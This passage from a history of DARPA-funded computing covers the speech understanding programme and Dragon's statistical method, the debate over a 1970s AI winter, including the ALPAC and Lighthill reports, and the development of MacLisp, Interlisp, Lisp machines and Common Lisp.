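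DARPA had tried to find a military user for speech understanding. During the research, Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt wrote a RAND report for the agency on promising military applications. But the 1971 specification did not name a military user, and a system for finding AI abstracts had no obvious one. Roberts, who had intended to continue the programme for another five years, had left DARPA in 1973.

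The computer scientist Mark Stefik, one of the decision's critics, wrote in 1985 of the danger of "prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on a young field. Hearsay-II and HWIM illustrate this danger better than Harpy, which was ready in time. The Hearsay-II and HWIM teams reorganised their systems very late, so the systems were evaluated at the deadline before they were finished.

Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research thought the work too valuable to lose. He persuaded Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1979, to pay for a survey of the programme's achievements and failures, which resulted in Lea's reports. Speech research as a whole continued in the meantime. At the 1977 conference, the Navy's Mike Curran counted more than a dozen government agencies supporting it, and said that government and industry spending was rising despite the end of DARPA's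 programme. More of the money was going to engineering and less to basic research.

### Dragon and the statistical approach

The programme's most influential product was probably Dragon, a system that James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974. Baker and his wife, Janet, had become interested in speech as graduate students at Rockefeller University, and moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and specialists they needed. James Baker described Dragon's method in his thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), prepared for DARPA and the Air Force's research office.

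Dragon used what researchers now call a hidden Markov model. Its network, like Harpy's, contained all the permitted sentences, but each step also had a probability. The system multiplied the probability that a speaker would take a path by the probability that the path would produce the observed sound, and chose the path with the highest product.

Suppose a sentence begins with either "till" or "tell". The word "till" would produce the observed sound with probability 0.6, and "tell" with probability 0.4, so on sound alone "till" is the better guess. But if "tell" begins one sentence in 10 and "till" only one in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for "tell" and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for "till", which makes "tell" nearly seven times as likely.

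Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 per cent for Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower because it searched every path. Lowerre designed Harpy, the programme's most successful system, after studying which features of the two systems mattered most. According to the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, he kept Dragon's network but removed the probabilities of moving from one point to the next, and searched only a few of the best paths. Those probabilities had been an important part of the statistical model that gave Harpy its basic structure.

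Reddy reported that the network in Dragon, Carnegie Mellon's statistical system, allowed only grammatically acceptable sentences, so people had supplied a good deal of its knowledge. A description quoted by the National Research Council, which says the system had "no knowledge of English grammar" and "nothing but numbers", therefore exaggerates the contrast with symbolic AI. But the mathematics did come from outside AI. The Council credits L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses with introducing the theory.

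Dragon is partly a counterexample to the complaint that ARPA's favoured laboratories shut out other approaches. The Bakers took a different approach from most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon, yet they developed it in a favoured laboratory with DARPA money. Reddy's policy of building several systems allowed this. But they had to move to such a laboratory before they could do the work.

In 1975 the Bakers joined IBM, where Frederick Jelinek's group was developing statistical models of language, which estimate how likely a word is from the one or two words before it. Unlike DARPA's contractors, IBM wanted to transcribe speech without relying heavily on a narrow subject or a restricted grammar. It called this speech *recognition* to distinguish it from speech *understanding*. The Bakers' system there had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to decode a sentence on a large IBM computer.

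The Bakers thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler products, and left in 1979. After a few years at an Exxon subsidiary, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a dictation program for personal computers that handled continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had asked for.

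### Tests agreed in advance

DARPA began funding speech research on a large scale again in 1984, as part of its Strategic Computing programme. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again, and IBM and Dragon Systems joined them. Because of the earlier dispute, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed in detail on how to measure the results.

The National Bureau of Standards helped to run the annual tests, which used carefully designed tasks and materials. Contractors could no longer choose a harder or easier language, as BBN and Carnegie Mellon had done in 1976. Groups without DARPA contracts also took part, including AT&T and Cambridge University. The researchers also met twice a year to review progress. At the March 1987 meeting in San Diego, James Baker contributed a paper on combining several knowledge sources, an idea more typical of Hearsay than of Dragon, according to the proceedings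 (DARPA, 1987).

In the same year, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx, which combined statistical learning with human knowledge about speech. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy called it the first system to accurately recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from any speaker. In 1971, Roberts had also wanted a system that worked with any speaker.

The yearly tests clearly showed which methods worked best, and the other groups quickly adopted them. The National Research Council thinks this brought new techniques into commercial products sooner but may also have reduced the variety of approaches. Dragon might have fared badly under yearly testing in 1974, when it was more accurate than Hearsay-I but far too slow to be useful.

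## Whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s

Interest in AI grew quickly through the 1970s, and there is little evidence that DARPA's total spending on it fell sharply. In the usual history, by contrast, funding and confidence collapsed between about 1974 and 1980. Researchers had made inflated predictions, the results disappointed their sponsors, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill turned the British government against the field, and DARPA made cuts in the United States. Parts of this account are true. American support for machine translation collapsed after 1966, and AI in Britain suffered for almost a decade after Lighthill's report.

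### Where the label came from

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, when speakers at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence used it as a warning. Companies were then investing heavily in AI. The speakers feared a chain reaction like a nuclear winter, in which researchers and then the press would lose confidence, and sponsors would then cut funding until serious research stopped.

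Accounts differ on who gave the warning. A February 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* names Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky and says both had lived through a winter in the 1970s. The article now names John McDermott instead of Minsky. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper about how language researchers deal with journalists, also says Schank and Minsky referred to a 1970s winter, and cites Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. In either version, people applied the label to the 1970s only in retrospect.

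Thomas Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column, suspects that online summaries did more than historians to spread the idea of a 1970s AI winter. A typical example is the EA Forum's short reference entry *AI winter*, which dates the winter to 1974–1980 and attributes it to DARPA's cuts, British policy and slow progress in speech recognition. By contrast, according to *NLP Meets the World*, the computer scientist James Hendler in 2008 treated a fall in American funding in the 1970s as one of three causes of the winter of the 1980s.

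The older account is still common. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, describes a winter, after the first wave of optimism, in which funding "all but dried up". *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) puts the first winter in the mid-1970s, after critiques by Lighthill, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and Minsky and Papert.

### Predictions and their deadlines

Herbert Simon made the best-known predictions. Haigh's column includes those from 1960, and *The Lighthill Report 1973*, an unsigned web history, includes those from 1957. The National Research Council lists a 1958 paper by Simon and Newell among the field's bold forecasts.

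| Year | Simon's prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem | 1967 |
| 1960 | Machines would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information | 1970 |
| 1960 | Machines could replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" | Well before 1985 |

Two of these deadlines had passed by 1973. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years late. Some scientists were still making similar forecasts in 1972. They wrote to Lighthill that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

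These predictions embarrassed the field, but it is harder to show that they reduced its funding. Licklider had not promised the Pentagon an automated command system by any date. SRI's offer of "tank-like patrol vehicles" probably mattered more to ARPA than Simon's forecasts, because it was part of a funding proposal. Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA too much and then felt they had to promise even more in the next proposal. He also said people at DARPA talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2-million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

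### Machine translation after 1966

The clearest collapse, that of machine translation research, came before the supposed winter. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded this research for about a decade when their joint working group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who later opposed ARPA's speech programme, chaired the committee, and Alan Perlis of Carnegie was a member.

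The committee first asked whether the government needed machine translation. Hutchins (1996) explains in *ALPAC* that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and officials who used Russian documents. It found plenty of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication. Outside translators took at least 65 days.

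Readers could also use the uncorrected output, but the committee assumed that it took twice as long to read as a good human translation. Because each reader's extra time cost money, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

In November 1966 the committee reported "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Hutchins thinks it was right that the translations were poor, but unfair to compare the output of general systems, some of them experimental, with that of a 1954 demonstration built to translate only a small, selected set of sentences. He also corrects the committee's often-repeated figure of $20 million for government spending, which included conferences, research abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He puts spending on American translation research at $12–13 million.

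The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. But some projects had already stopped, including Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University's had received no money after 1963. Others continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Pierce still wanted the government to support computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. According to a covering letter in ALPAC (1966), the Academy had asked him for a statement on this because of fears that the report would end that support too.

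At the same time, ARPA was expanding its AI programme, including McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford. One branch could therefore be cut severely during what many historians call AI's golden age.

### What Lighthill was asked and what he concluded

Britain's Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research in universities. By the early 1970s it was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an American PDP-10 computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the council was worried about costs. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, was known for his work on fluids, and had no background in AI.

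Lighthill read and corresponded for two months. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he later claimed payment for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. Haigh believes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar is more cautious. He shows that the council gave Lighthill "a preliminary steer", but also that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill might well have reached a similar verdict without it.

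The council published his survey with four replies, in a volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation**, which aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed text or working out chemical structures.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system**, which used computers to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.
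- **B, building robots**, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill used "robot" broadly enough to include programs that played chess or answered questions about toy blocks.

He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in the study of the nervous system. He found little in the "robot" category that justified the effort, and therefore doubted that AI was a single field. He predicted that the "robot" work would lose prestige and eventually money, while the other two categories would join neighbouring subjects, but he made no detailed funding recommendations.

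Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program may have to consider. A program that looks for useful groups of three facts has 161,700 groups to check if it knows 100 facts, and more than 166 million if it knows 1,000. Having ten times as many facts makes the work about a thousand times greater, so a method that succeeds on a small problem can be useless on a large one.

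AI researchers already knew this, and had relied on heuristics since the Logic Theorist. Lighthill replied, in effect, that heuristics came from human experience, so the intelligence in such programs was really human. He praised DENDRAL for its detailed chemical knowledge and called Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU exceptionally good, but thought its methods would fail in a much larger world. He also credited AI with list-processing languages, which he thought were useful well beyond the field.

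The replies were divided. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research, since the work had its own aim, to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour. McCarthy rejected the three categories. In a review that Agar quotes, he wrote that anyone who took them seriously would see that "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

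The introduction to the online edition of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to organise another major programme until September 1982. Britain therefore provides the strongest evidence for an AI winter in the 1970s, though British AI research depended heavily on one funding council and one controversial laboratory.

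### Did the report change American funding?

ARPA may have heard about Lighthill's inquiry before he published anything. Agar notes that ARPA was one of four American organisations involved in a meeting on Loch Tay in Scotland, and that a newsletter connected with the meeting printed a letter from Lighthill in June 1972. American researchers noticed the report. In May 1973 Nilsson and ten others, from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, wrote to Flowers. Charles Rosen of SRI sent his own letter two weeks later.

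However, letters from researchers do not show what their sponsors thought. The National Research Council credits the report with prompting the Pentagon's review of DARPA's AI programme, but also records a disagreement about its effect. The sociologist James Fleck thought it had considerably sharpened the focus of AI research, but Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said "it didn't affect this country".

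Amarel's view fits the surviving explanations better, since Licklider attributed the pressure in 1975 to Heilmeier and other Pentagon offices. Heilmeier and Lighthill both wanted research tied to a definite use, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's report caused an international collapse, and notes that the report coincided with wider changes in American support for science.

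### Haigh's evidence of growth

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership therefore grew by about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and slightly faster afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

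Conference attendance was also high, with nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, a figure Haigh takes from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field. In Google's collection of digitised books, use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. In 1979 researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, partly because they wanted more independence than the ACM allowed its groups.

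Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories had a harder time. In a later interview, summarised by the podcast network TWiT, he described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon while the field grew elsewhere. He thinks the idea of a general winter came from people at these laboratories, who were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

### Members are not money

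The membership figures rule out a general loss of interest in AI, but they are weak evidence about funding, because any ACM member could join SIGART without a research grant. SIGART's bulletin later described a field with a few large centres, many smaller groups, and a scattering of people in other subjects who thought AI might be relevant to them.

Even the loss of one of the three leading AI laboratories in the United States would hardly have affected SIGART's total membership. Stanford's laboratory, for example, had about 100 people in 1968. If it had closed in the mid-1970s and all of them had left SIGART, the group would have replaced them within three months, because it was gaining about 450 members a year.

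Haigh's other measures have similar limits. The count of a phrase in books includes books that attacked AI, several of which appeared in these years. The conference figure is for a single year, and Haigh compares it with the ten pioneers at Dartmouth in 1956, so it cannot show whether attendance dipped in 1974 or 1975. McCorduck noted that MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated the 1977 meeting. The membership figures therefore understate how much AI research depended on a few laboratories, but those laboratories were still producing much of the leading work in the middle of the supposed winter.

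Yearly figures for AI funding would be a better test, but the federal totals start too late. The National Research Council concluded that DARPA's funding for the main universities barely fell. That is hard to reconcile with a general policy of cutting large contracts to almost nothing, though Moravec may have been right about what some officials wanted. But American consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent in 1975, so a level budget would have been a cut in real terms.

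The number of doctorates is not much help either. The Council's count includes related fields, and because students take years to finish, a cut in 1974 might not have reduced the number of graduates until the end of the decade. The total also might not have fallen if other sponsors replaced DARPA. The Council reports that the Pentagon transferred several basic research programmes in computer science to the National Science Foundation after the Mansfield Amendment.

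*Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) offers a more useful way to think about the period. It describes the history of AI as many overlapping cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment, each with its own timing, instead of one wave for the whole field. The main setbacks of the 1960s and 1970s fit this description well:

| Area | When support ended or fell | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | About 1965–1971 | Army and Navy |
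| Machine translation | Mostly after 1966 | Defense Department, National Science Foundation, CIA |
| Robotics at SRI | 1972 | ARPA |
| AI in Britain | From 1973 | Science Research Council |
| Speech understanding | 1976 | DARPA |

At DARPA, only the speech programme ended between 1974 and 1980, although the slump in Britain lasted throughout those years. In the same period DARPA paid for new work on sonar, maps and aerial photographs, some of it at SRI, whose robot project had ended.

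## Lisp dialects, Lisp machines and the making of Common Lisp, 1964–1984

After 1962 Lisp came into everyday use in the AI laboratories that ARPA funded, and it soon split into dialects. Programs written in one dialect often would not run in another. In the 1960s ARPA paid for an ambitious successor, LISP 2, which did not catch on, and for a version at BBN that its other contractors could use. MIT later designed a computer especially for Lisp, and two companies grew out of that work. By 1981 DARPA's contractors were using so many dialects that the agency called a meeting about them. The people who wrote Lisp systems then agreed on a shared language, Common Lisp, with very little new money from DARPA.

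### LISP 2

In July 1963 a group met at Stanford to discuss LISP 2, the planned successor to LISP 1.5. Information International, Inc., a company of about twenty people, set out the plan for building it in *A LISP II Programming System* (1964), a proposal to System Development Corporation (SDC).

The new language would combine Lisp's lists with the notation and fast arithmetic of ALGOL 60, an international language for numerical work. In Lisp, the rule for calculating a factorial looks like this:

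`(COND ((ZEROP N) 1) (T (TIMES N (FACTORIAL (SUB1 N)))))`

In ALGOL 60 it is closer to ordinary mathematics:

`if n = 0 then 1 else n × factorial(n − 1)`

LISP 2 would accept the second form. A translator would turn it into an intermediate language much like LISP 1.5, which a compiler would then turn into machine instructions. Programmers could declare that n was a whole number, which helped the compiler produce faster code. If they left the declaration out, the system would assume a default type.

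Information International expected LISP 2 to take 18 months, with about 48 person-months of work from its own staff, 36 from SDC, and 11 from MIT's Project MAC for technical direction. The company's price for the first ten months was $133,500. A note in Abrahams (1966), a conference paper by the LISP 2 team, attributes the work to an ARPA Order carried out through an Air Force contract. The corresponding note in *The Implementation of LISP 2*, by Kameny, Hawkinson and colleagues, names ARPA's computing office. ARPA therefore paid for LISP 2 from the start, which it had not done for the original Lisp.

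The team began on the Q-32, the surplus air-defence computer that had come to ARPA in 1961. It was the only one of its kind, according to *SDC* (2010), a blog post on the company's Lisp work. Its 18-bit addresses could have reached 262,144 words of memory, but SDC never had more than about 49,000. According to McCarthy, quoted in McJones's *LISP 2 family*, SDC was getting an IBM 360/67, while Information International, MIT and Stanford preferred the PDP-6, so the partners decided to develop the language for both. SDC wrote specifications for the IBM version in April 1967 but never completed it.

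McCarthy said the LISP 2 project cost more and the collaboration was harder than expected. He came to regret its end, because research groups later spent much more on Lisps with fewer features. Paul McJones, who archived the project's papers, recalls in *The LISP 2 Project* that by 1971 LISP 2 had clearly not caught on, whereas LISP 1.5 had produced several successful dialects.

Those dialects were small, so a laboratory with a new computer could have a simple Lisp running long before LISP 2 was ready. *The Evolution of Lisp*, a history by Steele and Gabriel, who worked on several of the later dialects, reports that Peter Deutsch wrote a Lisp for BBN's PDP-1 in 1963, while he was still in high school.

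### The PDP-10 and its 18-bit addresses

The PDP-6 and its successor, the PDP-10, suited Lisp because one 36-bit word of memory could hold two 18-bit addresses, which made up a complete list cell. Special instructions moved either half of a word, which made *car* and *cdr* very fast. Other instructions handled the push-down list where Lisp saved unfinished work, so function calls were fast too.

Digital Equipment Corporation had discussed MIT's needs with it in the early 1960s and added features to help Lisp. MIT had also begun to use less IBM equipment because of a patent dispute with IBM over who had invented magnetic-core memory. The first program written for the PDP-6 was a Lisp, which Digital's staff and members of MIT's model railway club finished in the spring of 1964.

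An 18-bit address can identify 262,144 words. This was eight times the limit of the IBM 704, on which Lisp began, but still only about 1.2 megabytes. The Lisp system, the user's program and all its data had to share that space. By the mid-1970s AI programs were outgrowing it, and adding memory did not help because a list cell had no room for a longer address.

Digital later extended the PDP-10's addresses to 30 bits. A list cell holds two addresses, so it now took up two words instead of one, and implementers had to redesign nearly all of a Lisp system's internal structures. Only two Lisps made the change. Digital then abandoned the PDP-10 line for the VAX, which had longer addresses but was designed to run many small programs at once, while Lisp users usually wanted to run one or two very large ones.

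### MacLisp and Interlisp

In 1965 almost all Lisps were identical apart from trivial differences. Two dialects, MIT's MacLisp and BBN's Interlisp, then diverged and together dominated the 1970s. From 1973 Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto also developed Interlisp. Both ran mainly on PDP-10s, and ARPA was the main sponsor of the laboratories that used them.

MacLisp's developers put speed first. MIT's vision and robotics researchers needed fast arithmetic, and in the early 1970s a new compiler brought MacLisp close to FORTRAN's speed on numerical work. Digital's programmers responded by improving their FORTRAN compiler. The MACSYMA algebra group needed integers of any length, which MacLisp gained in 1970 or 1971. The group also wanted most of the PDP-10's memory for its own program, so MacLisp programmers used text editors and other tools that ran outside Lisp. When they couldn't find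 an answer in the manual, they read the source code or asked an expert down the hall.

ARPA did not pay for all of this work. Steele and Gabriel report that the MACSYMA group supported MacLisp from about 1972 with money from the Department of Energy. That department was created in 1977, so the earlier funds must have come from a predecessor or another sponsor.

Interlisp began as a service for ARPA's contractors. Warren Teitelman, who joined BBN in 1966, writes in *History of Interlisp* that the company won an ARPA contract in 1967 to provide a Lisp to other AI research sites. *The BBN 940 LISP SYSTEM*, by Bobrow, Darley and colleagues, describes an early version that extended LISP 1.5 with tools for tracing errors and an editor that worked directly on lists. The system gave users about 50,000 words of memory by keeping part of their work on a magnetic drum.

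Teitelman wanted to make programming easier at a time when most people worked on slow printing terminals and correcting a program was tedious. His best-known tool was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which tried to repair mistakes by itself. Interlisp also accepted a notation much like ALGOL's, and Teitelman published an example in which a user types:

`(IFFN=0 THENN 1 ESLE N*8FACTTORIALNN-1)`

Interlisp eventually turns this into:

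`(IF N=0 THEN 1 ELSE N*(FACTORIAL N-1))`

DWIM corrected spelling by comparing unknown words with a list of known ones. It replaced a mistyped 8 with a parenthesis because the two characters shared a key on the terminals of the time. Depending on the user's settings, it made such corrections automatically or asked first, and then stored them permanently. MacLisp users joked that it was tuned to Teitelman's own typing errors. Another tool, MASTERSCOPE, could show a programmer which functions in a large program called which others. Interlisp's programming tools won the ACM's Software System Award in 1992, according to *Interlisp Restoration Project*.

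| | MacLisp | Interlisp |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Fast programs and a small system | Help with writing and correcting programs |
| Programs stored and edited as | Text files, in a separate editor | Lists, in a built-in editor |
| A function gets too few values | Not allowed | NIL fills the gap |
| Typical users | MIT's vision and MACSYMA groups | Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, BBN, Xerox |

Even a small difference between MacLisp and Interlisp could stop a program from working. For example, functions that apply an operation to every item on a list expected the operation and the list in opposite orders in the two dialects. About a dozen implementers met at MIT in 1974 to look for common ground but achieved only a trivial exchange of features. MacLisp adopted Interlisp's rule that the *car* and *cdr* of NIL are both NIL, and Interlisp adopted a MacLisp method for changing how the system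 reads text.

### A computer built for Lisp

By the mid-1970s, fast computers were starting to become affordable for a single user. Deutsch published a proposal in 1973 for a single-user computer specially adapted to Lisp, and in 1974 Richard Greenblatt started a project at MIT to build one. He wanted the machine to cost less than $70,000, run a Lisp compatible with MacLisp, and store compiled programs in a third of the space they needed on a PDP-10.

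Each word in a Lisp machine included a few extra bits, called a tag, that identified the type of its contents. To add A and B, an ordinary computer running Lisp had to check whether A was a whole number, and then whether B was, before adding them. A Lisp machine could add them as whole numbers while checking both tags. If either was something else, such as a fraction, the machine switched to a more general routine.

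Tags also allowed lists to take up less space. On a machine with one address per word, a list of three items in ordinary cells needs six words. The compact version needs only three:

```
Ordinary:  [ A ][ to B ]    [ B ][ to C ]    [ C ][ NIL ]
Compact:   [ A, next ][ B, next ][ C, end ]
```

The tag "next" meant that the rest of the list started in the following word, so the machine did not need to store an address for it. If a program later had to change what came after B, there was no address to overwrite, so the machine created an ordinary cell elsewhere, with B in one half and the new address in the other. It then replaced the old word with an "invisible pointer", which automatically sent any program accessing B to the new cell.

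MIT first built a machine called CONS, then dozens of an improved version called CADR, both named after Lisp functions. Greenblatt had planned carefully for fast garbage collection, but the early machines ran without it for years. They had so much memory that a user could work for several days or even weeks before they had to save everything to disk and restart.

DARPA's spending on the Lisp machine is uncertain. The agency was the main sponsor of MIT's AI laboratory, so it probably covered most of the cost. Steele and Gabriel give Greenblatt's target price but no figure for DARPA's spending. At that price, a dozen machines would have cost up to $840,000, not counting the salaries of the people who designed them.

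Members of the laboratory wanted to sell the machine but disagreed about how, so they founded two rival companies. Greenblatt started Lisp Machines Incorporated (LMI), and most of the others, including David Moon, Daniel Weinreb and Thomas Knight, started Symbolics. Both were in business by the spring of 1981. They began by building copies of the CADR and licensed its software from MIT on the understanding that they would pass their improvements back, so they competed mainly on hardware. Symbolics soon brought out the 3600, which led the industry in performance for about five years, until shortly before the market collapsed. Xerox also sold Lisp machines, which ran Interlisp.

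### The meeting at SRI

As the PDP-10 declined, MacLisp's implementers began writing new Lisps for different computers. MIT had Lisp Machine Lisp and was developing NIL for the VAX. Richard Gabriel and others were adapting NIL for the S-1, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. At Carnegie Mellon, Scott Fahlman's group was writing Spice Lisp for a planned personal computer, and Berkeley had produced Franz Lisp for the VAX. Each was a plausible successor to MacLisp, but a program written for one might not run on another.

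On 12 March 1981 Robert Engelmore of DARPA's computing office invited implementers and users to discuss what to do about this. He expected several dialects to survive but hoped to find a single "community standard" that someone could maintain and distribute "in a professional way", as had happened with Interlisp. He also reminded them that the office's budget was limited. Jon L White, who maintained MacLisp at MIT, quoted part of the invitation in a chronology he wrote in August 1982, which Welch (1994) reposted in *CL History*. The chronology is especially useful because White wrote it only a year or so after the events, using email he still had.

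The meeting took place at SRI on 8 April. Interlisp's supporters, who had met the day before to plan their presentation, described one language and one set of tools that ran on more and more computers. The MacLisp groups each described a different plan. The audience laughed when Fahlman insisted that they were not in chaos but were "four well-defined groups going in four well-defined directions". White remembered the remark as four horses going in five directions. Based on that day's presentations, Interlisp looked like the obvious standard.

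Nils Nilsson of SRI then suggested to White, over a beer, that SRI could set up a centre to develop and maintain Lisp. The next day White, Gabriel and Guy Steele of Carnegie Mellon drove to Livermore together and discussed merging their projects. They told Fahlman that evening. According to White, Fahlman quickly saw the advantages of a common dialect "when presenting plans to funding agencies".

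DARPA was slow to support the plan. White recorded a mixed response in April and a discouraging one in July. In September, after a change of administration at the agency, the plan met with approval "but not with money". Hopes for a DARPA-funded centre at SRI soon faded, and White even heard that the agency was withdrawing from its project to put Interlisp on the VAX.

DARPA did help in less direct ways. It allowed Carnegie Mellon to spend some of its Spice money on Common Lisp, let the designers confer over the ARPANET, and provided network accounts for people who could not otherwise have taken part. Steele and Gabriel describe Ronald Ohlander, who later oversaw the agency's Lisp work, as a powerful friend of the language.

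### Designing a language by mail

White, Gabriel, Steele, Fahlman and two colleagues met at Carnegie Mellon in June 1981 and agreed on the main features. One was lexical scoping, which affects how a program finds the value of a variable. This function, for example, makes other functions:

```
(defun multiplier (n)
  (function (lambda (x) (* n x))))
```

Suppose a Lisp function takes a number n and returns a new function that multiplies its argument, x, by n. Calling it with 3 should produce a function that triples any number. In many older Lisp interpreters, however, the computer looked up n only when the new function ran. If the program was by then using the name n for another value, such as 10, the function would multiply by 10. Under lexical scoping, n keeps the value it had when the program created the function, so the result is always three times x. Guy Steele already knew the benefits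 of this rule from Scheme, a small dialect that he and Gerald Sussman had developed at MIT from 1975.

Steele based the first draft of the Common Lisp manual on the Spice Lisp manual. He called it the Swiss Cheese Edition because of the holes in it, and part of it was a ballot on questions the group had not settled. Members argued and voted by network mail, then met at Symbolics in November 1981 to deal with the hardest questions. White thought the first day went moderately well and the second degenerated into flaming, or angry argument. Later drafts included the Colander Edition, with more but smaller holes, and the Mary Poppins Edition, "Practically Perfect in Every Way". Steele's book *Common Lisp: The Language* came out in 1984.

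The mail system saved every message, so newcomers could read the whole discussion. But people were ruder in writing than in person, and nobody could tell from a message how strongly its author felt. Members wasted time writing careful arguments on points that had little support.

The group needed Symbolics and LMI, whose machines were then the most desirable computers for Lisp, and both companies joined. Steele and Gabriel found the companies' technical staff only mildly interested in having the same dialect on other computers. White reports that Russell Noftsker of Symbolics, who thought people who first learned Lisp on a VAX might later buy a Lisp machine, was more enthusiastic.

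Symbolics used its position in a dispute over NIL, which in Lisp means "false" and is both the empty list and a symbol. Most of the group agreed that they ought to reconsider this in a new language. Symbolics replied that the benefits were small compared with the work of converting existing programs. It threatened to withdraw unless the rule stayed as it was, and the others gave in.

Interlisp, which had looked strong in April 1981, had little influence on the result. Its representatives took part in the voting but complained that the group would decide few questions in their favour. In its stated goals, the group ranked compatibility with Zetalisp, the Symbolics dialect, above compatibility with MacLisp and Interlisp.

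### Who paid for Common Lisp

Stanford drafted a request to DARPA in January 1983, when the manual was nearly complete. *Proposal for Common Lisp Development* (1983) warned that Steele was leaving for a company and that Fahlman wanted to return to AI research, so someone else had to finish the work. Stanford offered to help complete the manual and to collect a library of tested programs for all of DARPA's contractors. It also wanted to define a small core of Common Lisp and write the rest of the language in terms of that core, so that a group with a new computer would have to program only the core.

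| | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $37,510 | $41,261 | $45,387 |
| Computer time | $12,000 | $14,400 | $17,280 |
| Travel, supplies and publications | $3,750 | $4,265 | $4,895 |
| University's indirect costs | $36,750 | $41,349 | $46,618 |
| **Total requested** | **$90,009** | **$101,275** | **$114,180** |

(The 1983 total is a dollar short in the original.)

The request came to $305,464 over three years, and nearly all the salary money was for one research associate. The drafters considered asking for more staff and a Lisp machine, but left this out of the final text. American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1965 and 1983, so in real terms Information International's first ten months on LISP 2 would have cost more than Stanford's whole three-year plan. It is unclear whether DARPA accepted the proposal.

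Computer companies paid for some of the work. Digital needed a Lisp to sell and gave Carnegie Mellon a short contract in January 1982 to develop Common Lisp for the VAX. It also sponsored a version at Rutgers University for its larger PDP-10 models. Charles Hedrick, who ran the Rutgers project, expected $70,000 from Digital, including the university's overheads. He said this would be "a drop in the bucket" if his group had to write a whole system.

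### DARPA's influence on the language

Steele and Gabriel think that Lisp might have died if the dialects had not come together in 1981, because DARPA did not want to keep paying for projects that were needlessly different. They may have overstated the danger, since they led the effort and Symbolics was already building a business on Lisp. But pressure from DARPA did make a difference. Implementers had met in 1974, under no such pressure by Steele and Gabriel's account, and achieved almost nothing. In 1981 implementers were planning a merger within a day of meeting DARPA's officials, and Fahlman was thinking about how it would look to sponsors. The decline of the PDP-10 also made agreement easier, because the MacLisp groups all had to write new systems anyway.

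DARPA had a role in the agreement but did not force it. The agency did not choose the dialect, and it turned down the centre that was supposed to maintain it. Stanford's 1983 proposal credits the implementers, who had decided that four incompatible versions were "intolerable to the research community". Franz Lisp's developers declined to join, for financial reasons according to the proposal, and continued on their own.

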